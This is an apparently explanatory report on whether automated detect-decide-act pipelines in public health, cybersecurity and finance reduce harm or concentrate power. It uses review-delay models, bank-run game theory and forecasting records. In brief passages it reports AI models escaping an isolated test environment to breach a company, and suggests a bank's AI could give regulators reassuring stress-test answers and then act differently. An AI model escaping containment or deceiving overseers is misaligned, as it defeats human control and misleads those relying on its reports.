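# Whether automated detect-decide-act pipelines in public health, cybersecurity and finance reduce harm or concentrate unchecked power

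## What these pipelines are and what is in dispute

A detect-decide-act pipeline turns data into an alarm, the alarm into a decision and the decision into an action, with some or all of those steps automated. Health agencies, network security teams, banks and public benefits offices run them. Some only show a warning on a phone, while others can order a quarantine, halt trading on an exchange or freeze an account. This report groups public benefits with finance because a state that automatically stops or recovers payments affects a household in roughly the same way as a bank that blocks its card.

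All of these systems use decision compression, which shortens the time between detecting a problem and acting on it by automating or removing the steps in between. Supporters point out that infections, intruders and stolen money move fast, so a late response may do little good. Critics answer that those steps are often where somebody would have noticed a mistake or refused to go along with it, which can be true even of a system that needs to act fast.

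### From data to correction

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system may analyse information fully automatically but leave all actions to people. They also warned that automation changes what people do and can give operators new coordination work, rather than simply replacing them.

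Their list ends with the action, but much happens afterwards to the person affected, so a full description needs three more stages: notice, appeal and correction.

A held payment is an example of such a pipeline. The bank collects data about the transfer, the device that sent it and the customer's past habits. It may add reports from other banks to create fused data, which means records from separate sources joined so that one system can search and act on them together. Detection software flags the transfer as unusual and raises an alarm. A decision rule, such as "hold anything above this risk score", turns the alarm into an action, in this case holding the money. The customer then receives notice, perhaps by text message, perhaps only through a refusal at the till. To appeal, the customer usually phones the bank and proves who they are. Correction means releasing the money and also fixing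 whatever record or setting caused the alarm. If the bank releases the money without fixing the cause, it may well stop the same customer again next week.

Isolating an infected computer follows similar steps. Monitoring software on the machine records which programs run and what they connect to. If the pattern matches an attack, the software cuts the machine off from the network, usually leaving one channel open for the security team. The user notices that nothing loads and calls the help desk, and a technician cleans the machine or confirms that it is safe, then reconnects it. Automated isolation can also happen on a much larger scale. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe electricity grids in which software has only milliseconds to cut off a compromised substation before the failure spreads, while the procedures that regulators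 prescribe take minutes at best. They call this mismatch the "governance latency gap".

Exposure notification systems act by warning people. In a common design, phones exchange random codes by short-range radio. When one user reports a positive test, other phones check their stored codes for matches and warn their owners if the contact met a threshold of closeness and duration. Owners may ignore the warning, so they have little to appeal. That changes, even with the same software, if a law or an employer requires people who receive a warning to stay at home.

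The harm an error does depends partly on whether the action is reversible, meaning that someone can undo its effects quickly and almost completely. Reconnecting an office laptop after ten minutes nearly undoes the effects of disconnecting it, but releasing a held payment after two days does not undo the harm if the money was a deposit due the afternoon it was held.

### The OODA loop and decision compression

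The usual model for this kind of speed comes from air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, known by its initials as the OODA loop. A pilot who completes the cycle faster gets "inside" the opponent's loop and acts on current information while the opponent is still responding to the last situation. Boyd's version was looser than later diagrams suggest. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he used the term from at least the mid-1970s, was still describing a linear sequence in 1989, and did not need a sketch of the loop until a briefing in the early 1990s.

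The model suits some civil pipelines better than others. Hackers and fraudsters watch what defenders do and adapt, as an enemy pilot would. A virus spreads quickly but makes no decisions that a faster defender could disrupt. The model also leaves out harm to people who are not opponents, such as a customer whose payment the bank holds by mistake.

Military writers have recently used "decision compression" to describe the shortening of this loop. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* applies the term to targeting cycles that shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. The idea is older. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes a 2017 work by the retired general John Allen and the technology executive Amir Husain, who defined hyperwar as conflict with human decision-making "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop.

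The 2026 war in Iran offers a concrete case of such a pipeline. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and quotes the head of US Central Command as saying that work which had taken hours and sometimes days now took seconds. For *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, Angelo (2026) interviewed Craig Jones, a researcher on war at Newcastle University, who said that the path from gathering intelligence to a bombing mission could take up to six months in the Second World War and Vietnam. Jones also thinks that AI multiplies the degree of error by orders of magnitude, but the article gives no count of errors to support this judgment. The figures on speed do not establish that the decisions were good.

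Three objections to shortening decision time carry over to civil systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party which deliberately cuts the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time to excuse skipping the precautions that the laws of war require. Those laws do not govern banks, but the reasoning is still useful because a shortage of time can come from a system's design as well as from the threat. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) adds that a faster loop leaves less time to verify the data, and that speed does not help once an adversary controls what the system observes.

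Homeland Security News Wire's *Untying the Ooda Loop* makes a different complaint, that the race for speed is turning the loop into a one-way line from prediction to action. Commanders merge observation and orientation into one automated recognition step and lose the feedback that let the loop correct itself. In a civil pipeline, that feedback comes largely from appeals and corrections. An operator who automates everything up to the action but leaves appeals and corrections to an understaffed phone line has built something close to what the article describes.

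### A person in the loop, on the loop or absent

The vocabulary for human involvement also has a military history. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. In general terms, a human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human input.

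These labels do not have firm boundaries. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive used "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for the on-the-loop case, but Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Human Rights Watch also called some supervised weapons "fully autonomous" where the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. That view classifies a system by what the person can actually do, and the same test works for a bank. A fraud analyst who had to clear 600 alarms in an eight-hour shift would have 48 seconds for each. That analyst would be in the loop on the organisation chart, but might miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

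*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) goes further, arguing that once machines have taken over data fusion and intelligence analysis, human presence in that part of the process is ineffective for almost any purpose. Watson argues more mildly that algorithms shape which signals and options people see, so people keep their agency but exercise it under conditions the machine has set. The Pentagon's Agent Network, described in War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, is a system of this type. Since June 2026 it has been turning intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, while humans still select the targets.

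There is still a case for letting machines do the analysis. War on the Rocks also describes an exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of theirs were viable. A single vendor had cleaned and prepared the data and the trial lasted two weeks, so the gap may shrink in ordinary use. Even so, a person who redoes the machine's analysis may do it worse. Reviewers probably add most when they have information that the machine lacks. A bank employee, for example, can phone the customer, which is one reason to doubt that the strong claim about military analysis holds everywhere.

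Financial regulators have begun to use finer scales. The Mills Review, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in July 2026, has five levels, according to Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. At the first, "operator", AI assists on request. The next two are "collaborator" and "consultant". At the fourth, "approver", a human signs off on key steps. At the fifth, "observer", a human only monitors, so the scale does not cover systems that run without human monitoring.

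### Fixed rules, statistical scores and AI agents

A fixed rule is an instruction such as "hold any transfer above £5,000 to a new recipient". The same input always gives the same result, and anyone who can read the rule can check whether the system followed it. A statistical score comes from a model fitted to past cases and estimates how closely a new case resembles the bad ones. Someone must set a threshold before the score triggers any action. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also produces more false positives, which are alarms or actions against a person, account or machine that had done nothing to warrant them. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools repeatedly to pursue a goal and chooses its next step as it goes. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish agents from ordinary automation by who has discretion. Ordinary automation carries out a response that people approved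 in advance, while an agent selects among several permitted responses according to context.

Yazdinejad and colleagues write that cybersecurity currently relies on rules and predefined playbooks, that some adaptive features are emerging, and that fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual or at an early stage. In electricity grids, automatic responses are typically limited to the network. Software may block traffic, but a human must authorize changes to the logic of a safety relay. Their paper is a policy analysis and does not count deployed systems.

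The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of AI in UK finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 196 firms responded, but that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, which do not represent the whole sector. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

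In the 2024 edition of the survey, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. That 2% is a share of AI uses, not of firms, so it shouldn't be confused with the new figure. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that firms worldwide now report wider use of generative and agentic AI than of supervised learning, the technique behind many statistical scores. But four of the five most common uses were in the back office.

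So agents are common in finance, but few have authority to act against a customer. Automatic action may still be common, because these surveys cover only AI, and a bank can block a card with a few lines of ordinary code.

### Why most alarms can be false

The same arithmetic determines how often an alarm is right, whether a rule, a score or an agent raises it. Suppose a bank screens a million accounts, of which 1,000 are criminal. The base rate, the share of all cases checked that are the kind being sought, is 0.1%. The test catches 90% of the criminal accounts. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags, is 1%.

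The test finds 900 of the 1,000 criminal accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent ones, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. If the bank freezes every flagged account, it freezes about eleven innocent accounts for each criminal one.

In general, with base rate b, catch rate s and false positive rate f:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

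The test's precision is low mainly because so few accounts are criminal. If a tenth of them were, the same test would have a precision of about 91%. The original test classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but a test that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate by the same measure.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Applying another test of the same quality to the 10,890 flagged accounts would leave about 810 criminal and 100 innocent ones, a precision of 89%, but the two tests together would miss 190 criminals instead of 100. This is the statistical case for a human reviewer. It weakens to the extent that the reviewer looks at the same data and makes the same mistakes, or simply accepts the machine's result.

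A precision of 8% may be tolerable when a flag triggers a text message asking "was this you?" but intolerable when it freezes someone's salary.

### Harm and power as separate questions

Power over a pipeline is unchecked to the degree that one party can trigger actions that outsiders cannot see or stop, and that the people affected must get undone at their own expense. Researchers can investigate this in any system by asking who can trigger an action, who can see it, who can stop it and who must undo it, which error rates do not show.

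For the office laptop, the answers are fairly reassuring. The security team triggers the isolation, the user sees it at once, a technician can reverse it and the employer bears the cost. The held payment looks worse, because the customer may not learn the reason and has to follow it up. The substation is harder still because, as Yazdinejad and colleagues point out, regulators who ask who isolated part of a network may find that no human acted at that moment, which leaves responsibility spread among designers, operators, vendors and owners. Blocked traffic may also disrupt outside operators before anyone has notified them. Relying on suppliers makes it less clear who can stop a system. Lewis Silkin reports that third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rate as highly material, and that only a minority of firms had tested plans for leaving their cloud providers.

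A pipeline can reduce harm and concentrate power at once. For example, a payment system could halve fraud losses and also let one official freeze any account in the country without telling the owner. The official would have that power even if no official had yet abused it. Showing the benefit requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what losses would have been without the system. Evidence of the power includes permissions, logs, contracts and laws, and whether any outsider has ever reversed a decision. The power can also grow through function creep while the benefit stays constant. Function creep is the use of a system or its data for a purpose other than the one it was approved for.

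The evidence of benefit and the evidence of harm also come from different systems. Researchers mostly measure benefits in systems that worked well enough to stay in use and whose operators were willing to share data. Auditors, journalists and courts mostly investigate systems after something has gone wrong. Readers therefore cannot use the successful evaluations to estimate how often pipelines are abused, or the scandals to estimate how much harm other pipelines prevent.

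## Theoretical models of when acting sooner reduces harm

Acting sooner helps most when harm grows by itself while people are still deciding, as in outbreaks, network intrusions and bank runs. An hour's delay has very different effects in each.

### What a delay costs

Early in an outbreak, infections grow roughly exponentially. If there are N infections when the alarm sounds and the number doubles every d days, then after t days there are

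N × 2^(t/d)

If infections double every three days, officials who deliberate for six days face four times as many infections, and those who deliberate for twelve days face sixteen times as many. If the measure they choose then shrinks the outbreak at the same rate whenever it starts, the six-day delay also makes the rest of the wave four times as large, because every later infection descends from those present when the measure began.

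This is a strong argument against slow committees but not against a short human check, since a one-hour review adds only about 1% to the number of infections at the same doubling time. Growth also slows as people become immune or start avoiding each other. An alarm based on the first few cases is more likely to be wrong than one based on hundreds.

Intruders in computer networks leave much less time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from first access to another system, an interval it calls breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one case, intruders began taking data within four minutes of getting in.

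*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers investigations by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Much of that fall probably reflects a change in how criminals divide the work, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in.

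Both companies sell protection against fast attackers, and their figures come from their own work, so neither sample represents intrusions in general. Some of Kutscher's other figures also weaken the case for speed. In 2025 the median intruder spent 14 days in the network before detection, up from 11 the year before, and in espionage cases the median was 122 days. Responding to an alarm in a second instead of an hour helps little when the alarm comes two weeks after the intruder got in.

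Kutscher did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, but there has since been at least one clear case. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a July 2026 test in which two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face over the internet, with no human directing them. Officials without a commercial interest are also worried. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, names AI agents' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks as her most immediate concern for financial stability in her speech *Agents of change*, although she gives no breakout times.

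Bank runs have also become fast. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023 (Federal Reserve, cited in Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*). International rules require banks to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of outflows. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics doubts that this will give enough protection once AI manages banks' cash.

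Speed can also help one party without reducing total harm. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, according to Danielsson, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. Moving first may mostly have determined which banks bore the losses. Any estimate of the harm from delay therefore has to count everyone's losses.

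### A break-even condition for human review

Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, also called precision. Let L(t) be the harm if the system acts on a true alarm after a delay t, so L(0) is the harm even with an instant response. Let C be the harm from a wrong action, and q the share of false alarms that a reviewer stops. Assume for now that the reviewer never blocks a true alarm.

Acting at once has an expected cost of

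pL(0) + (1 − p)C

Reviewing first delays the response to true alarms but stops some of the false ones, so its expected cost is

pL(t) + (1 − p)(1 − q)C

Acting at once is better when the first cost is lower than the second, which simplifies to

p[L(t) − L(0)] > (1 − p)qC

The left side is what waiting costs, and the right side is the harm to innocent parties that review prevents.

If p = 0.05, so that 19 alarms in 20 are false, and q = 0.5 and C = 1, the right side is 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.475. Dividing by 0.05 gives a threshold of 9.5, so acting at once reduces harm only if delay does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a wrong action. If the action is reversible and C is only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.95. If q = 0, the right side is zero and review adds only delay. For the bank whose screening test had a precision of about 8%, the same q gives a threshold of about 5.6 times the harm of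 a wrong freeze.

Whether to act before review depends on the size of the outbreak as well as its exponential growth. Suppose L(0) is 1 and harm doubles every three days. Review is then worthwhile if it takes less than about ten days under the 9.5 threshold, or just under three days under the 0.95 threshold. If the outbreak is already 100 times larger when it is detected, and a wrong action does the same harm as before, a single day's delay adds 26 units of harm. This exceeds both thresholds, so officials should act at once.

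In a network, harm probably grows in jumps. An intruder on one laptop may do little damage until they move to a second machine. A ten-minute review then adds almost no harm if the intruder takes 29 minutes to make that move, but a great deal if they take 27 seconds. The operator has to average the harm from delay over all intruders, and a few very fast ones could account for most of it.

Real reviewers also dismiss true alarms. Let m be the share of true alarms that they dismiss and H the harm if nobody acts at all. Acting at once is now better when

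p[L(t) − L(0)] + pm[H − L(t)] > (1 − p)qC

If reviewers dismiss a tenth of true alarms and H exceeds L(t) by 50, with the original numbers otherwise unchanged, review adds an expected loss of 5 per true alarm. Acting at once is then better when the loss from delay exceeds 4.5, rather than 9.5. If H exceeds L(t) by more than 95, acting at once is better even if review is instantaneous.

A good reviewer therefore has to tell true alarms from false ones, and a high q alone does not show that someone can. Someone who dismissed half of all alarms at random would have q = 0.5 and m = 0.5. If the alarms were worth acting on, this reviewer would do only harm. We need experiments to find out how well people distinguish true alarms from false ones.

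Review can also come after the action. A bank can hold a payment at once and have an analyst check it within the hour, so a customer the analyst clears is delayed by at most an hour. If c is the harm from a wrong action that lasts only until the review, the original condition applies with c in place of C. This is probably the best theoretical argument for automating reversible actions, but it depends on the review taking place, because without it the customer bears the full C.

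The condition also assumes that the response does not affect whether the alarm is true. That's reasonable for an infected laptop, which stays infected whether or not anyone disconnects it, but in a bank run the response can make the alarm true.

### Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a run

In a paper with Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, Danielsson (2024) uses game theory to study how AI affects financial crises. They assume that a bank pursues profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. When a serious shock arrives, each bank can stay, by holding its assets or buying from frightened sellers, or run, by selling and withdrawing its funding from others. Staying is the better choice unless a crisis follows, in which case running is better because the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Each bank therefore has to guess what the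 others will do, and each one that runs gives the rest more reason to follow, an effect economists call strategic complementarity.

A much simpler calculation than the paper's own model shows how speed matters. Suppose a bank loses 1 unit if it sells needlessly and 9 if it holds too long in a real crisis. It does better to sell once it puts the chance of a crisis above 10%. If faster rivals raise the loss from selling late to 19, that threshold falls to 5%. The bank then sells on a weaker signal, and its sales make the crisis more likely for everyone else.

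Shared data makes this worse by reducing disagreement. When banks interpret a shock differently, some sell while others buy, and the buyers limit the fall in prices. AI systems with similar training and the same data suppliers are more likely to sell at the same time, which leaves few buyers. Each system may also react to the others' trades as if a crisis had begun.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to take minutes or hours. They also expect AI to smooth out small shocks, because a market stabilises quickly when AI systems all choose to stay in it. Markets would then look calmer on most days but be more likely to suffer extreme crashes, and a central bank that mainly watched daily volatility might conclude that AI had made markets safer.

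The assumption of shared suppliers has some support. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) reports that the three largest providers accounted for 44% of the third-party AI models UK financial institutions used in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. There is less support for the assumption that AI makes the decision to run. Danielsson says bank treasury departments, which manage liquidity, are already among the largest users of AI in banks. But Breeden cites evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank shows that human depositors can also withdraw their money very quickly.

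Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) put less weight on speed. Their report for the European Systemic Risk Board, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, ranks it fifth among the features of AI that can worsen systemic risk, behind monitoring difficulties, concentration, uniform models and overreliance. They point out that authorities never tried to match the speed of high-frequency traders, and that this had no apparent systemic consequences. They expect AI to be different because firms are adopting it much more widely. They may be right, but high-frequency trading is the closest precedent, and it is some evidence against the model.

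Fu and colleagues built a simulation that comes close to this game. In each episode, fifteen depositors, all running on the same language model, decided over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of episodes. When depositors could form a coalition that restricted withdrawals, failures fell to 26%, and the researchers found that stabilisation depended on broad commitment early in the game. The 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would collapse, because the researchers deliberately chose settings in which the bank could either survive or fail. The simulation also cannot show whether people would have done better, since only AI agents took part. The results do suggest that AI agents can start a run without being instructed to cause one, and that a credible commitment can stop it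 if it comes early enough.

### Automatic lending and AI-to-AI links

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that central banks need tools that work at the same speed. Central banks now mostly decide case by case whether to lend in a crisis. Under the proposal, lending facilities would open automatically once market indicators crossed preset thresholds. Banks, and perhaps other large firms, would receive cash or securities against collateral agreed in advance. To protect itself against losses, the central bank would lend less than the collateral's market value (the reduction is called a haircut). A bank that can count on this money has less reason to run, so a credible facility might prevent a run without lending anything.

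They also propose linking the authorities' AI systems directly to those of banks. A central bank could present every bank's system with a hypothetical fall in bond prices, collect the responses, calculate their combined effect on the market and then ask again. Repeating this might reveal the level of stress at which all the banks would sell together, without requiring them to share their underlying data. During a crisis, the central bank could test possible interventions in the same way and carry out the best one, either automatically or with a human on the loop.

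Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a well-prepared central bank would make runs less likely. This is plausible, but they do not derive it from the formal game, which has no central bank.

Emergency lending looks like a good candidate for automation under the break-even condition, because delay may do great harm, while a needless loan costs little if the borrower repays it. But the condition applies to one decision at a time, and a standing promise to lend also changes how banks behave before a crisis.

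Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024), a column republished by Naked Capitalism, argues that known triggers for central bank intervention need not increase it. If AI systems can predict that the central bank will step in after prices fall by a certain amount, they will not coordinate on strategies that pay only when prices fall further. This argument applies better to traders who would profit from a crash than to a bank that buys risky assets because it expects emergency cash after a large fall. Collateral and haircuts limit that problem, but someone has to set the haircuts before knowing what the collateral will be worth in a panic.

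Danielsson also gives an argument against his own proposal. *The global financial system in 2026* (Danielsson, 2026) compares financial rescues to the old US policy of fighting every forest fire, which let undergrowth build up until some fires became too large to put out. On this view, authorities that fight every crisis use up their capacity to respond and make the rare, extreme crisis worse. An automatic facility risks doing this because it lends whenever the threshold is crossed. The central bank could reserve it for very large falls, but the facility would then do less to stop a run at the beginning, when stopping it is easiest.

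Firms can also game a known trigger. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research finding that volatility rises sharply as prices approach the thresholds at which exchanges halt trading, which makes a halt more likely. A lending trigger might have a similar effect if firms that wanted cheap cash could push an indicator past the threshold. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, acknowledges that a poorly designed facility would allow gaming. Central banks have traditionally avoided this by staying vague about when they will help, but that vagueness would also lead a bank's AI system to predict that help won't arrive in time and to sell early. A central bank could perhaps publish the trigger but base it on several indicators that no single firm can move.

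The AI-to-AI links have a related weakness. Danielsson warns that AI can get a portfolio through a stress test without changing its underlying risk. A bank's system could presumably also give a central bank reassuring answers and then act differently under real stress. The answers might also be wrong because crises are rare and AI has little data on them to learn from. Danielsson calls this "wrong-way risk" and thinks that central banks using the same models as the banks will have the same blind spots. These problems are a good reason to use the links for exercises in calm periods before letting them control an intervention.

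### Whether kill switches solve the problem

Many people propose off switches for fast automated systems. Breeden says that having a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is probably unrealistic, and raises the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for their own AI models or protocols for reporting the models' failures.

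Danielsson doubts that off switches would work as well for AI as trading halts do for markets. A trading halt suspends one activity temporarily, but a bank may be unable to operate without the AI system that manages its liquidity, so switching that system off could do more damage than leaving it on. When many systems interact across institutions, stopping one may leave the others to react to its absence. Some members of an expert group raised a similar concern in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), and the group also discussed whether AI agents could act too fast for kill switches and trading halts to keep up.

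Pulling a kill switch is itself an action with its own C in the break-even condition. C is low when the system falls back to something harmless, as when a trading program stops placing new orders, and high when no person or simpler program is ready to take over. A kill switch therefore needs a working fallback that its owner tests regularly.

### Perrow on accidents and Bainbridge on operators

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to distrust speed in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly, with little slack in which to pause or improvise, so an unexpected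 failure can spread before anybody understands it. Perrow added that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Decision compression tightens coupling almost by definition, since it removes the slack between steps. Fused data and shared suppliers create more ways for one failure to affect another. As a result, C in the break-even condition may have no stable value. Wrongly isolating one laptop does about the same harm each time, but a wrong action that triggers other automatic actions, as has happened in some outages, can do thousands of times more harm. Such cascades are hard to foresee from records of ordinary days.

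Perrow's critics have good counterexamples in aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Researchers on "high reliability organisations", among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied both and attributed their safety to constant training, spare capacity and a habit of letting whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) with a history of near misses in the control of US nuclear weapons, some of which safety measures had helped to cause. Perrow's theory is also hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling.

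Fast automatic action can also loosen coupling. When a defender's software disconnects an infected machine, it separates that machine from the others and interrupts the fast chain of events the attacker started. By contrast, a bank that sells automatically in a falling market passes the shock on to other banks. Perrow's objection therefore applies much more strongly to the selling than to the disconnection, even if both take a second.

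In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator must watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their skills fade when they do not practise. If the machine also decides faster than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether its output looks acceptable. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

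This undermines treating q as fixed. An organisation that sends its reviewers more alarms, gives them less time for each and lets them lose practice will lower q. As q approaches zero, the break-even condition favours removing the reviewers. An organisation can therefore create the evidence for full automation by running its human review badly. Before accepting such evidence, a regulator would want to know what q was when reviewers had enough time, information and training.

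Bainbridge's argument has several replies, some of which she offered herself. Operators can practise on simulators or regularly do part of the work by hand, and designers can make failures obvious instead of letting the system compensate until it suddenly cannot. Danielsson and Uthemann go further and argue that people cannot effectively supervise AI at machine speed, and that insisting on human approval could make a financial crisis worse. They are probably right about approval before the action where seconds matter. But people can still set the limits beforehand and review the action afterwards, provided that the system can wait in a safe state. The limits have to be much tighter for a hospital's patient monitors, which often cannot stay disconnected for an hour as an office laptop can.

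## Simulations and competitions with fused data and automated responses

Simulation is one way to set such limits before an emergency. Engineers or officials build a model of the network, epidemic or payment system and test a response on it before the response can affect anyone. Fused data should make the model more realistic, because outbreaks and money laundering both span organisations that keep separate records.

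Supporters of this idea in the US want a National Strategic Computing Reserve, a standing stock of computers, data, software and experts for use in emergencies. In March 2025 officials, researchers and technology companies met to plan the methods it would need. Their precedent was the consortium that gave COVID-19 researchers access to supercomputers. They suggested using the reserve to contain cyberattacks on the power grid, find bottlenecks in drug supplies and run live models during outbreaks. They hoped it would replace ad hoc judgments with rigorous ones.

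The meeting produced a research agenda but did not test whether simulation improves decisions. Participants listed large gaps, including incompatible data from different agencies, poor ways of explaining uncertainty to decision makers, and few testbeds for practising a series of decisions. They recommended regular exercises, perhaps twice a year, which could show whether a response is feasible in ten minutes or only in three months. This is worth checking because a pipeline cannot use a simulation that finishes after the decision.

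### How a simulation enters a pipeline

Analysts fit a model to recent data, for example by estimating how fast infections are growing. They then run it forward once for each available response, including doing nothing. A person or a program chooses the response with the best projected result, and the analysts refit the model as new data arrive.

Small errors in the fit cause larger errors in the projection over time. If infections rise by 5% a day, they reach 1.05^28, or about 3.9 times their starting level, after four weeks. If the true rate is 6%, they reach 5.1 times that level, 30% more than projected. After one week, the gap is only 7%.

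Choosing between responses also requires an estimate of each response's effect. Suppose officials assume that closing schools would cut daily growth from 5% to 2%. Infections would then reach only 1.7 times their starting level after four weeks. Data on current growth cannot confirm the 2%, which has to come from earlier outbreaks, experiments or guesswork. Analysts can score a forecast of what will happen, but not a projection for the option officials rejected, because once the schools close, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed open. Most of the available evidence tests forecasting and detection, with much less on the choice of response.

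### How well epidemic forecasts have done

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008, used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, a week or two before the official figures came out. It missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated about twice as many visits as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

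Google's engineers had picked the search terms from 50 million candidates by matching them to only 1,152 data points, so some matches were almost bound to be coincidences. Google also kept changing its search engine, which changed what people typed. Simply projecting the CDC's figures forward gave better results, even when those figures were a few weeks old. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

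The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up in April 2020, provides much better evidence, because dozens of teams submitted forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models with a baseline forecast that weekly deaths would stay at the previous week's level. The Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, had 39% less error than the baseline when forecasting one to four weeks ahead. It beat the baseline in every state, and its 95% ranges contained the reported number of deaths 90% of the time.

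Forecasts were less accurate further into the future. Across the teams that covered all 50 states, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The two teams that forecast twenty weeks ahead had roughly three to four times as much error at that range as at one week. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

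Case forecasts did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that 95% ranges contained the reported number less than half the time during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. After several such failures, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the ensemble's 95% ranges in most places at every horizon.

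European teams had similar trouble. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the ensemble's three- and four-week-ahead case forecasts were no better than a simple baseline. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, which covers 32 countries, describes changes in trend as particularly hard to forecast.

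This is a problem for decision compression, because cases rise before deaths and so give officials more time to act. A pipeline that set restrictions from four-week case forecasts would probably have imposed them too late as cases rose and kept them too long as cases fell. One-week forecasts of deaths were more reliable, but deaths follow infections by weeks, so these forecasts would have been more useful for moving staff and supplies between hospitals than for stopping a wave.

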